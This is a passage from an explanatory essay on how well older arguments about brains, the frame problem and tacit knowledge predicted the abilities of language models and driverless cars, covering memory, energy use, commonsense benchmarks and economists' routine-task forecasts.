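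The proof is mathematical and doesn't show whether brains use the same method. Gershman and colleagues suspect that they do, and propose that the medial temporal lobe stores the keys and the cortex stores the values. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) tests language models against the psychological principle that people remember something to the extent that the cue overlaps with what they noticed when they learned it.

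### How Chatham's list turned out

Chatham was not predicting ten failures, but it is now possible to say which of his differences mattered.

| Chatham's difference (2007) | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Brains are analogue, computers digital | Irrelevant: digital networks work well |
| 2. Brains find memories by content | Reproduced in software, by attention |
| 3. Brains work massively in parallel | Reproduced, largely by graphics processors |
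| 4. Brains have no central clock | Irrelevant |
| 5. Short-term memory is unlike a computer's working memory | No need to copy it |
| 6. Brains have no separate hardware and software | Irrelevant, and the separation lets people copy a trained model |
| 7. Synapses are more complex than logic gates | True, but one number per connection was enough |
| 8. The same parts of the brain process and remember | Still matters, for learning and energy use |
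| 9. Brains reorganise themselves through experience | Reproduced in training, but usually not afterwards |
| 10. Brains have bodies | Unnecessary for language, though robots are another matter |

Chatham's bonus point was that the brain was far bigger than any computer of the time. He wrote that an accurate model of the brain would need 225 million billion interactions, even before counting most of the glia, but language models became useful with far fewer.

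The first difference is the one that most clearly did not matter. Developers often make a finished model even less analogue by rounding each parameter to one of only 16 values, which saves memory and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The brain may not be purely analogue either. *Computers vs. Brains* (Aamodt and Wang, 2009) mentioned that Wang's laboratory had found synapses flipping between a strong and a weak state, much like a computer storing a one or a zero.

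Under the same heading, though, Chatham wrote that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had shown in the 1960s that very simple networks could not solve certain problems, had wrongly assumed larger ones could not either. Extra layers do not help if each unit only multiplies and adds, because one layer can do the work of several, but the number of layers matters a great deal if the units respond nonlinearly. Deep learning depends on this effect, which Chatham presented as a fact about realistic, analogue neurons but which is equally true of digital ones.

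### Did AI have to repeat evolution?

Even if building AI doesn't require copying the brain's parts, it might require repeating the work that produced them. Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, estimated how much work that was in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the main steps of his estimate.

Baum treated evolution as a search for a short program that copes with the world. Evolution could not have tried every possible program, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. There are already about 10^30 possible programs of 100 bits, and he put the useful information in human DNA at about 80 million bits. Evolution had tried very roughly 10^35 creatures on the way to people, so it must have searched much more efficiently. If finding a good program of *n* bits took about *n*⁴ attempts, 80 million bits would take about 10^32,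 which is fewer than the number of creatures evolution had tried.

Baum argued that children learn quickly because evolution has already done most of the learning. He wrote that someone who learns a language mainly has to "learn labels for complex computational modules" that the genes help to build.

The physicist Steve Hsu drew a forecast from the book in *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (Hsu, 2008). He wrote that AI would somehow have to replicate what evolution had done, and that the computing power needed looked out of reach even if computers kept improving for a long time. People usually asked what it would take to simulate a brain, he pointed out, and forgot to ask what it would take to evolve one. He did not expect any machine in his lifetime to pass a strong version of the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a person. He thought the best hope was "to cheat by using what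 nature has already given us", by emulating the brain.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that about 10^25 neurons are alive in the world's animals at any time, about a tenth of them in insects. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. (The inputs they list give 10^34 for the lower figure, but this makes little difference to the argument.) The best supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

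But Shulman and Bostrom did not conclude that AI was out of reach, because engineers could skip much of the work. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve a metabolism for them. Evolution also wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of the selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. They thought shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, but found no good way to tell which.

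The actual reduction in computation was enormous. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 language model, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations. A machine running for a year at even the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's speeds would perform about 3 × 10^38, roughly ten trillion times as many. Later models have used more computing power than Llama, but nowhere near enough to close that gap.

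One reason is that people write the program that does the learning. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares this program to the genome, and training to what an animal learns in its lifetime. On that comparison, engineers do what evolution did for animals. Training also yields far more information from each attempt than evolution does, because backpropagation calculates how to adjust every parameter, while natural selection depends only on whether a creature left descendants.

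The training text probably matters as well. People with evolved brains wrote it, so a model that learns to predict it picks up some of the results of evolution without repeating evolution's search. Hsu was right that the best hope was to cheat, but developers did it by training models on human writing instead of copying the brain.

### How much data a child needs

Baum's explanation of why children learn so fast has held up better than Hsu's forecast. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words. That is at least 270,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13, which is fewer than 100 million according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text.

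The comparison is a little unfair to the model. Much of its text covers subjects that few 13-year-olds know, such as chemistry, law and programming, and the text is in dozens of languages. Children also get a great deal of information from seeing, touching and moving, which word counts don't include. That information can't fully explain how children learn language, because blind children learn to talk well too.

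BabyLM's results suggest that part of the gap comes from how developers usually train models. In the first contest in 2023, the best entries, trained on 100 million words or fewer, matched models trained on vastly more text on some grammar tests, but they had learned much less about the world. Developers of commercial models have had little reason to use less text, since it was plentiful and more of it made the models better.

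Once trained, a language model can learn from very few examples. If a user makes up a word and defines it in one sentence, a good model can use it correctly in the next. It does this through attention, without changing its parameters. But the keys and values that attention uses for the conversation are only a short-term memory. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) explains that the system discards them when it has finished. The model then has to read the definition again, whereas a child who learns a new word may still know it the next day.

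### Learning without forgetting

The eighth and ninth items on Chatham's list, the last two that still apply to language models, are both about learning. In a brain, using a memory slightly alters it, and experience keeps reshaping the whole system. In most language models in use, conversations don't change the parameters, which stay as they were at release unless the developer trains the model again.

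Retraining a model can make it lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the research, this "remains the central obstacle" to learning continually and is worse in large language models. The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training examples with the new ones, but it requires storing the old examples, which privacy rules increasingly restrict. A model can generate imitations instead, but these do not yet match the real examples closely enough. Other methods add new parameters for every task, so the model keeps growing. Researchers have concentrated on preventing forgetting and seldom measure whether old knowledge helps a model learn something new faster, as it often does for people.

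Companies that want to add a language or a body of regulations to a finished model therefore have two main choices, according to *TFGN* (2026). They can retrain the whole model, which is too expensive to do often at the largest sizes, or attach a small extra set of parameters for each new subject, in which case the system also has to select which set to use. *TFGN* proposes a design that avoids both, and reports almost no forgetting when a model with 8 billion parameters learned from three new bodies of text in turn. Each contained about a billion tokens, far less than a leading model's original training set, so the result is promising but does not show whether the method would work for years of continuous learning.

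For now, developers give models a different kind of memory. A program saves notes about a user or project as ordinary text, searches them later and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. Each note is stored separately, so adding one leaves the others unchanged. This is the kind of computer memory that Freeman contrasted with the brain, and developers use it because it is easy to correct and doesn't alter what the model learned in training.

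People who do the same job for years get better at it in ways they could not write down. Models can do without this kind of learning for tasks that last a day, but lacking it is probably a disadvantage in work that depends on long experience of one place or one group of people. Of the differences on Chatham's list, the brain's ability to keep learning is the one AI most likely still needs.

### Energy

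Aamodt and Wang thought energy would be a serious obstacle. In a column for Olivia Judson's New York Times blog, they argued that Kurzweil had overlooked important differences between brains and computers when he predicted that machines would out-think people within a few decades. A blogger who admired Kurzweil objected in *Minds and Machines* (2009) that they had sneered at careful calculations, but they had answered Kurzweil with a calculation of their own.

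Aamodt and Wang guessed that each synapse stores one byte, which gives a whole brain about a petabyte (a million gigabytes). If storage kept improving at the usual rate, a computer the size of a brain would hold that much by 2025 or 2030. But chips' power use was also growing fast. The two wrote that by 2025 the memory of an artificial brain would need nearly a gigawatt, as much as all of Washington, D.C., while a real brain runs on about 12 watts.

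They were right about the storage. Solid-state drives that hold 122 terabytes went on sale in 2025, and nine of them hold more than a petabyte in less space than a brain. But the estimate of a gigawatt was more than four million times too high, because each drive uses at most about 25 watts, or about 225 watts for all nine. Power per chip had grown, but storage per chip had grown much faster. AI did not need a petabyte anyway. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

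Calculation needs much more power than storage, and the brain still uses far less power for it than AI hardware does. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, draws up to 700 watts, nearly 60 times as much as a brain, and the largest models need several such chips at once. This is partly because of Chatham's eighth difference, that the brain stores and processes information in the same place, at the synapse. A computer spends much of its energy moving parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

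Many users can share the same chips, however, so each answer can use little energy. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text question to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours. A 12-watt brain uses that much in 72 seconds, less time than most people would take to write a detailed reply. Long tasks, in which a model may work for hours, use far more.

The difference in energy use is greatest in training. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. The chips were rated at 700 watts, so this comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 2,100 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. But a company can copy the trained model onto as many computers as it likes without training it again.

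## Did a machine need a body to grasp what is relevant?

The last of Chatham's ten differences was that brains have bodies. In his 2007 paper, Dreyfus argued that having a body was decisive, because only a creature with a body and needs can tell what matters in a situation. Kassan had raised a similar problem about language the year before. Both men described a real difficulty and were right that hand-written rules would not overcome it. Dreyfus's further claim, that a machine would need something like a human body, now looks doubtful because language models have picked up much common sense from text.

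### The frame problem

When someone moves a ball from one box to another, the ball's location changes, one box becomes empty and the other full, but the fridge stays white and the stove stays off. Salay uses this example in *Why Dreyfus’ Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI* to show why such an ordinary event was hard for symbolic AI to handle. A program that reasons from written rules can infer nothing without a rule, so it needs one rule for the fridge staying white when the ball moves and another for the stove staying off. With *M* possible actions and *N* properties, that makes *M* × *N* rules. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need 100,000 rules, nearly all of them for properties that an action doesn't change.

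John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. The obvious remedy is to assume that everything stays the same unless a rule says otherwise. This was very hard to express in logic, but in 1997 Murray Shanahan published a version that worked.

By then philosophers were using the name for the wider problem of how a system finds what is relevant in a changing situation without checking everything it knows. A red traffic light means stop, for example, unless a police officer is waving cars through after an accident. A programmer can add a rule about police officers, but can't foresee everything that might ever matter. Checking every fact takes too long. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with an imagined robot that had to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The bomb went off just after the robot had worked out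 that pulling the battery out on its wagon would not change the colour of the walls.

### Dreyfus's argument in five steps

Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, expected that a few million facts would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought the real problem was "knowing which facts were relevant in any given situation". Minsky suggested that programmers could describe typical situations, such as a birthday party, and list the facts that normally matter in each. He called such a description a frame.

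Dreyfus based his reply on two philosophers, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had studied how people deal with everyday things. His argument goes like this:

1. People do not start with bare facts and then attach meaning to them. They perceive things as already mattering. When a classroom gets too warm, "the windows solicit us to open them", while nobody notices the chalk dust in the corners.
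2. A program that stores representations of the world does start with bare facts. None of them matters more than any other, so the program has to search for the ones that are relevant now.
3. Rules of relevance don't solve this, because the program must also find out which rule applies. Before it can use the birthday frame it has to recognise a birthday party, which takes another frame, and so on without end.
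4. People avoid the problem because they cope skilfully instead of searching. Experience has tuned their bodies to their surroundings, so they respond to a change only if changes like it have mattered before.
5. What matters to people depends on their needs, their size, the way they move and their culture. A machine that is to learn to act intelligently in the human world would therefore need all these too.

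In the paper's closing section, the fifth step is that programmers would have to include "a model of a body very much like ours", with its needs, desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. So Dreyfus accepted that a simulated body would do in principle, without flesh or even a robot. But he thought that supercomputers containing detailed models of human bodies and brains "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world", so his conclusion was "never" for practical purposes.

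Dreyfus also did not think that just any body would be enough. Brooks had built robots that constantly consulted their sensors instead of a stored description of the world. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but said the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do. Brooks's humanoid robot, Cog, had achieved none of its goals and was already in a museum.

Dreyfus's hardest example was betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, its past results and its jockey. But an expert who hears that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, or that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, sees at once that this could decide the race. Because anything can be relevant to anything else, this ability had once seemed "magical" to Dreyfus. By 2007 he thought Freeman's work on rabbits' brains might explain it.

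### Wheeler's objection

Dreyfus's paper reviewed a book by Michael Wheeler, a philosopher who also admired Heidegger. Wheeler (2008) replied the next year in *Cognition in Context*. He accepted most of Dreyfus's diagnosis but called his solution "radically incomplete". Telling an engineer that people always find themselves in a meaningful situation doesn't help unless someone can also explain how a mechanism could do so.

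Wheeler's example was the female cricket, which finds a mate by turning towards whichever ear vibrates more. The nerve cells that pass on the signal respond properly only to the rhythm of a male of her own species, so she never has to sort relevant sounds from irrelevant ones. Barbara Webb had built a robot on the same principle.

The cricket stores no picture of the world, which fits Dreyfus's argument that any approach using representations must "face the frame problem head on". But Wheeler also described a robot that did use representations. As it steered towards a light, it made short-lived maps of the obstacles, recorded only as directions to avoid. It did not have to search for the relevant map, because each one existed only for the next movement. Wheeler concluded that representations cause a regress only if they are independent of any context, and Salay also thought Dreyfus had gone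 too far in rejecting all of them.

Wheeler acknowledged that his examples covered relevance only within a single kind of task. Switching between tasks in a world with no fixed list of them was harder. He suggested that networks whose parts continually alter one another might be able to do this, but admitted that the evidence was "far from decisive".

### The parade permit and Cyc

The same problem comes up in reading. Kassan took an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Here "they" means the group, but if "feared" replaces "advocated", it means the committee. The grammar is identical, so a reader has to know something about committees, protests and violence. Kassan wrote that this knowledge was "potentially unlimited". He also saw a vicious circle, since a program had to parse a sentence to understand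 it, but had to understand it to parse it. He called natural language "thus far an insurmountable barrier" for AI, which was fair in 2006.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write this knowledge down, and his staff entered facts and rules by hand. As Kassan recounts, Lenat predicted that by 1994 Cyc would contain 30–50% of "consensus reality" (roughly, what everybody knows) and would be learning more by reading for itself, and that by 2001 it would have knowledge of human breadth and depth. The team's 1990 "midterm report" implied that the project would finish in about 1996, but even the best outcome it described was only a foundation for true AI in 2015. Lenat's main collaborator, R. V. Guha, left in 1994 and said a year later that people generally viewed Cyc as a failed project. Lenat's statement that "We stand on the threshold of success" was still on Cyc's website in 2002.

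Cyc never reached human-level common sense. Dreyfus had been predicting this kind of failure since the 1960s, and in this case both his conclusion and his reason for it have held up. Adding more facts did not help enough, because the system also needed a way to determine when each fact was relevant.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using sentence pairs like Winograd's as a test of understanding. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase. Any method that ignores the changed word gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it does no better than guessing, while people get about 95% right.

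*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the only contest took place in 2016, with six programs and 60 pronoun questions, mostly without the paired design. The best program scored 58%. Most of the others relied on knowledge their makers had added to suit the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. In May 2019, Kocijan and his collaborators reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November, another team had reached 90.1%.

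Both teams took language models and trained them further on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Kocijan's program hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities the network assigned to each possible replacement. Nobody programmed in the fact that large things don't fit into small ones. Kassan's circle was not an obstacle either, because the network used all the words of the sentence together instead of parsing first and understanding afterwards.

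It is less clear that these programs had common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the test's designers in 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this narrow task without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the designers, concluded that he was right. In 37 of the 273 sentences, simple associations gave the answer away. In one, a tree had crashed through a roof and the program had to work out what needed repairing, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. The sentences had also been on the web for years, so some of the answers may have been in the networks' training data. When other researchers corrected for these weaknesses and scored the test more strictly, existing models scored significantly lower.

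### How language models avoid the regress

In the third step of his argument, Dreyfus assumes that a system looks up a rule to find out what is relevant. A language model instead uses attention, which compares the current word with all the earlier ones. Training determines what counts as a match, and the calculation stops after a fixed number of layers, so the model never needs a rule for choosing rules.

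In a sense the model does check everything, which the frame problem was supposed to make impossible. Dennett's robot considered irrelevant facts one at a time, but a graphics processor can make thousands of comparisons at once. This works as long as everything the model needs fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time.

A trained network is also more like Dreyfus's skilled person than like Minsky's program, because the network and the person both respond to a situation directly from past experience, without consulting a rule. Dreyfus was not hostile to neural networks, and Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, criticises him for being too receptive to them. His first four steps could therefore be broadly right about people and symbolic AI even if his fifth is wrong. Wheeler's view of representations has held up better than Dreyfus's, since language models contain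 representations, such as the one for Texas described earlier, that have not led to a regress.

In March 2019, Crease (2019) still called the frame problem "a core issue" in AI research in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*. Eight months later, a program got 90% of Levesque's sentences right.

Some of Dreyfus's defenders now accept part of this. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which follows Heidegger, grants that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem but objects that they calculate relevance without caring about it. *Framing the Predictive Mind* (Reynolds, 2024) uses the frame problem to argue against the theory that human minds work by prediction. Both objections may be correct, but they concern what a mind is. Dreyfus's conclusion was also about what a machine could learn to do, and a machine may be able to do something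 without caring about it.

### Do models borrow other people's bodies?

A stronger defence is that language models have no bodies but learn from people who have them. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that people's experience leaves patterns in their language, and that models reuse these patterns without understanding them. For example, a model that has never been cold can learn from many thousands of sentences that people shut windows in winter. On this view, a model's success shows only that the bodies needed for common sense can be other people's.

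This is probably right about where the common sense comes from, but it gives up Dreyfus's fifth step. He thought programmers would have to supply a model of human needs, movements and culture, and had no chance of doing so. If a network can learn what matters to people from what they write, nobody has to supply that model. Someone could reply that a language model has, in effect, learned a rough model of a human body and way of life, so Dreyfus's condition was correct. In that case, he was wrong to think nobody could meet it. Either way, his argument gave no good reason to expect failure, at least for tasks that people do with words rather than with their hands.

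Durt and colleagues themselves write that in a practical sense models "seem to know which facts are relevant" in many but not all situations. Their example was GPT-3, a 2020 model that learned only from text, so its abilities can't have come from pictures.

Other critics held that text could never be enough. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle learn meaning", because meaning connects words to things outside language. Durt and colleagues answer that the words people write together partly reflect how they use those words in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the claim that a system given only text cannot understand statements about the world. This argument usually came with a practical prediction that such systems would be unable to handle ordinary language, and that prediction has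 failed, whatever "meaning" requires.

*Sense-Making Reconsidered*, written from within the tradition that ties thought to living bodies, accepts that models have "effectively overcome the commonsense knowledge problem in practice". The tradition must then accept either that a machine can make sense of things without a biological body or that skilled use of language doesn't require making sense of things. The essay favors the first option, because the second would also weaken the claim that people's thinking depends on their lived experience.

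*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) takes the opposite view, attributing models' tendency to state invented facts to their lack of a world in Heidegger's sense. But developers have made such errors rarer by changing training, without giving models bodies, so the lack of a body can't be the whole explanation.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

Dreyfus's defenders can also point out that models still misjudge relevance. In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of 53 models got it right every time in a later trial. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026)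 calls the question a clean modern example of the frame problem, since the car's location is unstated.

Li and colleagues noticed that a right answer also proves little, because a model that always recommends driving would give it. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that, like Winograd's sentences, differ by only a few words. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp reverses the sensible choice. They measured how often a model chose the more demanding option, such as driving, when it was necessary, and subtracted how often it did so when it was not. A model that always chooses the more demanding option scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it was not, so it scored 0.82. Human raters scored 0.87. DeepSeek V4 Pro did very slightly better than the raters, and the other nine models did worse. Li and colleagues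 also used the human ratings to decide which questions to keep, which somewhat inflates the human score.

This is better evidence of common sense than the Winograd results. The questions were new, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers, and the pairs expose a model that uses a blanket rule. The models did worst on questions where an object had to be present, as in the car wash example.

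Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found much worse results with 1,145 questions of another kind. Each asks for help with a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and adds numbers that invite the model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with the plan 54.8% of the time. Eight of the models managed less than 30%. Four models took both tests, and their order is almost reversed:

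| Model | Li and colleagues: score on pairs | Wu and colleagues: impossible plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.88 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.84 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 41.2% |

Part of the reason is probably that every plan in the second test is impossible, which favours models that object readily, whereas the first test penalises needless caution. The second test is also harder in a way that matters to Dreyfus's argument, because the model has to notice the problem unprompted. In the first, it chooses between two options, which give it a hint about what the decision depends on. But Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed, so their figures can't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

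When the researchers asked about the same facts without the distracting task, models that had gone along with the plan could usually state them. Some had mentioned the problem before going ahead. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, went ahead in 86% of the cases where it had recognised the problem. This is the gap Dreyfus described to Minsky between having a fact and seeing that it matters now.

The gap is not evidence that a machine needs a body to close it. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 10 percentage points more of the impossible plans than version 4.6, and GPT-5.5 rejected 4 points more than GPT-5.4, though none of these models has a body. Wu and colleagues also found that short extra instructions removed much of the problem, but such instructions are less dependable. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that one set of instructions produced the right answer to the car-wash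 question every time in a 10-line prompt, but at most 30% of the time in a 60-line prompt like those used in commercial products. In the paired test, extra instructions improved results in only one of twelve comparisons.

### Relevance in long tasks

The defenders' best evidence comes from agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task on their own. Everything an agent reads or does adds to its text. A long enough task overflows the context window, and performance can suffer well before that. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near either end. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a 2025 study of agents that carried out tasks on websites. They succeeded in 40–50% of short tasks but in fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed within a long history, even though the information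 they needed was still in the window. Mostly they lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that agents often fail to keep track of what they have already done.

An agent has to notice when something it read hours ago becomes important, which is close to the harder problem that Wheeler left open. Dreyfus would have said the failures happen because an agent's goal is only one more piece of text, whereas a hungry animal doesn't forget that it is looking for food.

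Even so, *MEMENTO* (2026) notes that the length of task agents can handle alone has grown steadily, and it treats choosing what to keep as something a model can learn. *CarryOn* (2026) gives that choice to a separate program, which keeps a short summary of progress and selects passages from the agent's records before each step, including ones it left out earlier. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes a simpler method, which shows the agent the state of its own working memory and lets it recover anything it has removed from an archive. Agents given this display showed that they already had some ability to manage their memory. None of these methods gives the agent a body, but keeping a note of the goal in view does part of what hunger does for an animal.

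## Could a computer drive when nobody could write down the rules?

Dreyfus thought that no set of rules could capture what a skilled person does. Some economists argued more narrowly, about jobs, that a computer could take over a task only if somebody could state the rules for doing it, which nobody could do for driving. By late 2026 driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week, even though nobody had written down how people drive.

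### Routine and non-routine work

In the late twentieth century, American employers wanted more and more college graduates, and economists suspected that computers were the reason. To explain the link, Autor, Levy and Murnane divided jobs into tasks in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. A task was non-routine if people did not understand the rules well enough to program them. Their examples of non-routine tasks included driving a truck, legal writing and medical diagnosis.

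They took the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot put into words, such as how to recognise a face. Polanyi had used driving as an example himself, pointing out that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motor car can replace a driver's skill. Applied to computers, the argument goes like this:

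1. A computer only carries out explicit instructions.
2. Before it can do a task, a programmer therefore has to write down the rules that people follow when they do it.
3. Nobody can state those rules for driving, because drivers' knowledge is tacit.
4. So a computer cannot drive.

This is the argument from unwritable rules. It also shaped the paper's model of the economy:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (non-routine labour)^β

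Here β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers appear only in the first bracket, where they can replace routine workers. As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, the bracket grows, and each hour of non-routine work becomes more valuable. Autor and colleagues found that their model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998. That finding is about the past, so it doesn't depend on what computers learned to do later. Truck driving was outside the formula, because Autor and colleagues expected computers neither to replace truck drivers nor to help them much.

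Autor and colleagues worded their forecast carefully. They wrote that driving in city traffic needed abilities that "cannot at present" be described in programmable rules, and that non-routine thinking did not "(yet)" lend itself to computers. A footnote in the paper mentioned that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. But one of their examples of a non-routine task, reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque, was already out of date, because LeCun's neural networks had been reading cheques for American banks since the 1990s.

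### The left turn

The best-known version of the argument comes from *The New Division of Labor* (Levy and Murnane, 2004), a book for a wider audience. Levy and Murnane describe a driver turning left across traffic, who faces "a wall of images and sounds" from oncoming cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman, and has to judge where each of them is and whether it is dangerous. The newspaper columnist John Naughton quotes the passage in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*. Levy and Murnane wrote that putting this knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult" outside highly structured situations. They also found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replicate a driver's behaviour, a sentence Frey and Osborne quote in *The Future of Employment* (2013).

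They wrote that the boundary between human and computer work "shifts as computer scientists expand what computers can do", and did not say that computers would never drive. Others left out this qualification. In 2005 MIT News described non-routine work as "the kind that computers cannot do". In a passage from their 2014 book, reproduced on the web page *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee took the conclusion to be that driving would remain a human task "for the foreseeable future".

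Levy and Murnane were partly responsible for this reading. They expected the boundary to keep moving in the same direction, making expert thinking and complex communication ever more valuable, and they based their advice to schools on that expectation. But many people shared their view of driving. Naughton wrote that ten years earlier he would confidently have listed safe driving in a crowded city among the things computers could not do.

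### Why economists underestimated machines

Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, pointed out that economists kept making this kind of mistake. They had said that legal writing and medical diagnosis could not be automated, and both soon were, at least partly. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another such task, and an app that identified birds from photographs came out later that year.

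Some of Susskind's cases prove less than he suggests. He mentions two American restaurant chains that gave customers 100,000 tablets to order from, soon after a paper had said that waiting at table was hard to automate. Customers entered their own orders on the tablets, so no machine had learned to do a waiter's job. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this in 2003, when they noted that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without being able to make polite conversation.

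His diagnosis is more convincing than his examples. The mistake is in step 2, which assumes that a machine must follow the same rules as a person. Autor stated this assumption in 2014, when he wrote that a program must make the machine "precisely simulate" the steps of a task that a programmer has fully understood. According to Susskind, the assumption came from an older kind of AI, in which a specialist explained how they did a task and a programmer turned the explanation into rules. A computer does need explicit instructions, but they can be instructions for learning from examples. Kassan also missed this possibility when he assumed that people would have to write a large neural network line by line.

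The economist David Autor suggested that learning machines work out the tacit rules that people follow without knowing it. Step 2 would then still hold, and only step 3 would need correcting. Another economist, Daniel Susskind, disagreed because many machines use rules that no person follows. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and in one game it played on the fifth line from the edge, a move that experts had considered awful. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself for three days, so it can't have been uncovering human players' tacit rules.

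Both explanations partly fit driving. When Stanford's team prepared its car for the 2005 desert race, a person drove it, and the program treated the ground the driver chose to cross as examples of safe ground. The program learned from the driver's judgement without anyone putting it into words, much as Autor describes. But driverless cars also use information that no driver has. Naughton retells a story about a Google engineer whose car slowed on a dark country road for no apparent reason. The engineer thought it was a bug, then noticed a deer beside the road.

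Susskind proposed replacing "routine" with "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do the task by following some set of rules, whether or not people follow those rules. This corrects the error but helps little with forecasting, because the surest way to find out whether a task is routinisable is to build a machine that does it. In an earlier version, Susskind acknowledged that the rule in the 2003 paper was not expected to hold indefinitely.

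### How a driverless car turns left

Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, describe the main parts of a driving system. In a left turn across traffic, they work roughly like this:

1. **Finding its position.** The car carries a detailed map that its makers prepared in advance. It predicts what its sensors should detect at its estimated position, compares this with what they do detect, and uses the difference to correct the estimate to within a few centimetres.
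2. **Perceiving.** Cameras, radar and lidar scan the junction. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. The system then has to recognise what each object is, such as a van, a cyclist or a traffic light.
3. **Predicting.** The system estimates where everything that moves will be in the next few seconds. An oncoming car might continue, slow down or turn.
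4. **Planning.** Suppose the turn takes four seconds. An oncoming car 75 metres away at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles an hour) will arrive in five seconds, which leaves a margin of only one second, so the car waits. If the next one is 150 metres away, the margin is six seconds and the car can go.
5. **Controlling.** The system turns the plan into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes.

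The car repeats steps 1 to 5 many times a second because other drivers react to what it does. For instance, someone may slow down to let it through, which makes the earlier prediction wrong.

Engineers can code the arithmetic in step 4 and many traffic laws by hand. They can't write down how to recognise a cyclist in a camera image, so they train neural networks on labelled examples. Prediction also relies heavily on training, because recordings of real traffic provide the right answers by showing what happened next. Planning was once mostly hand-written code, but developers have moved more and more of it into trained networks. Most of the knowledge that Levy and Murnane thought somebody would have to articulate is in the parameters of these networks.

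### From the desert to the city

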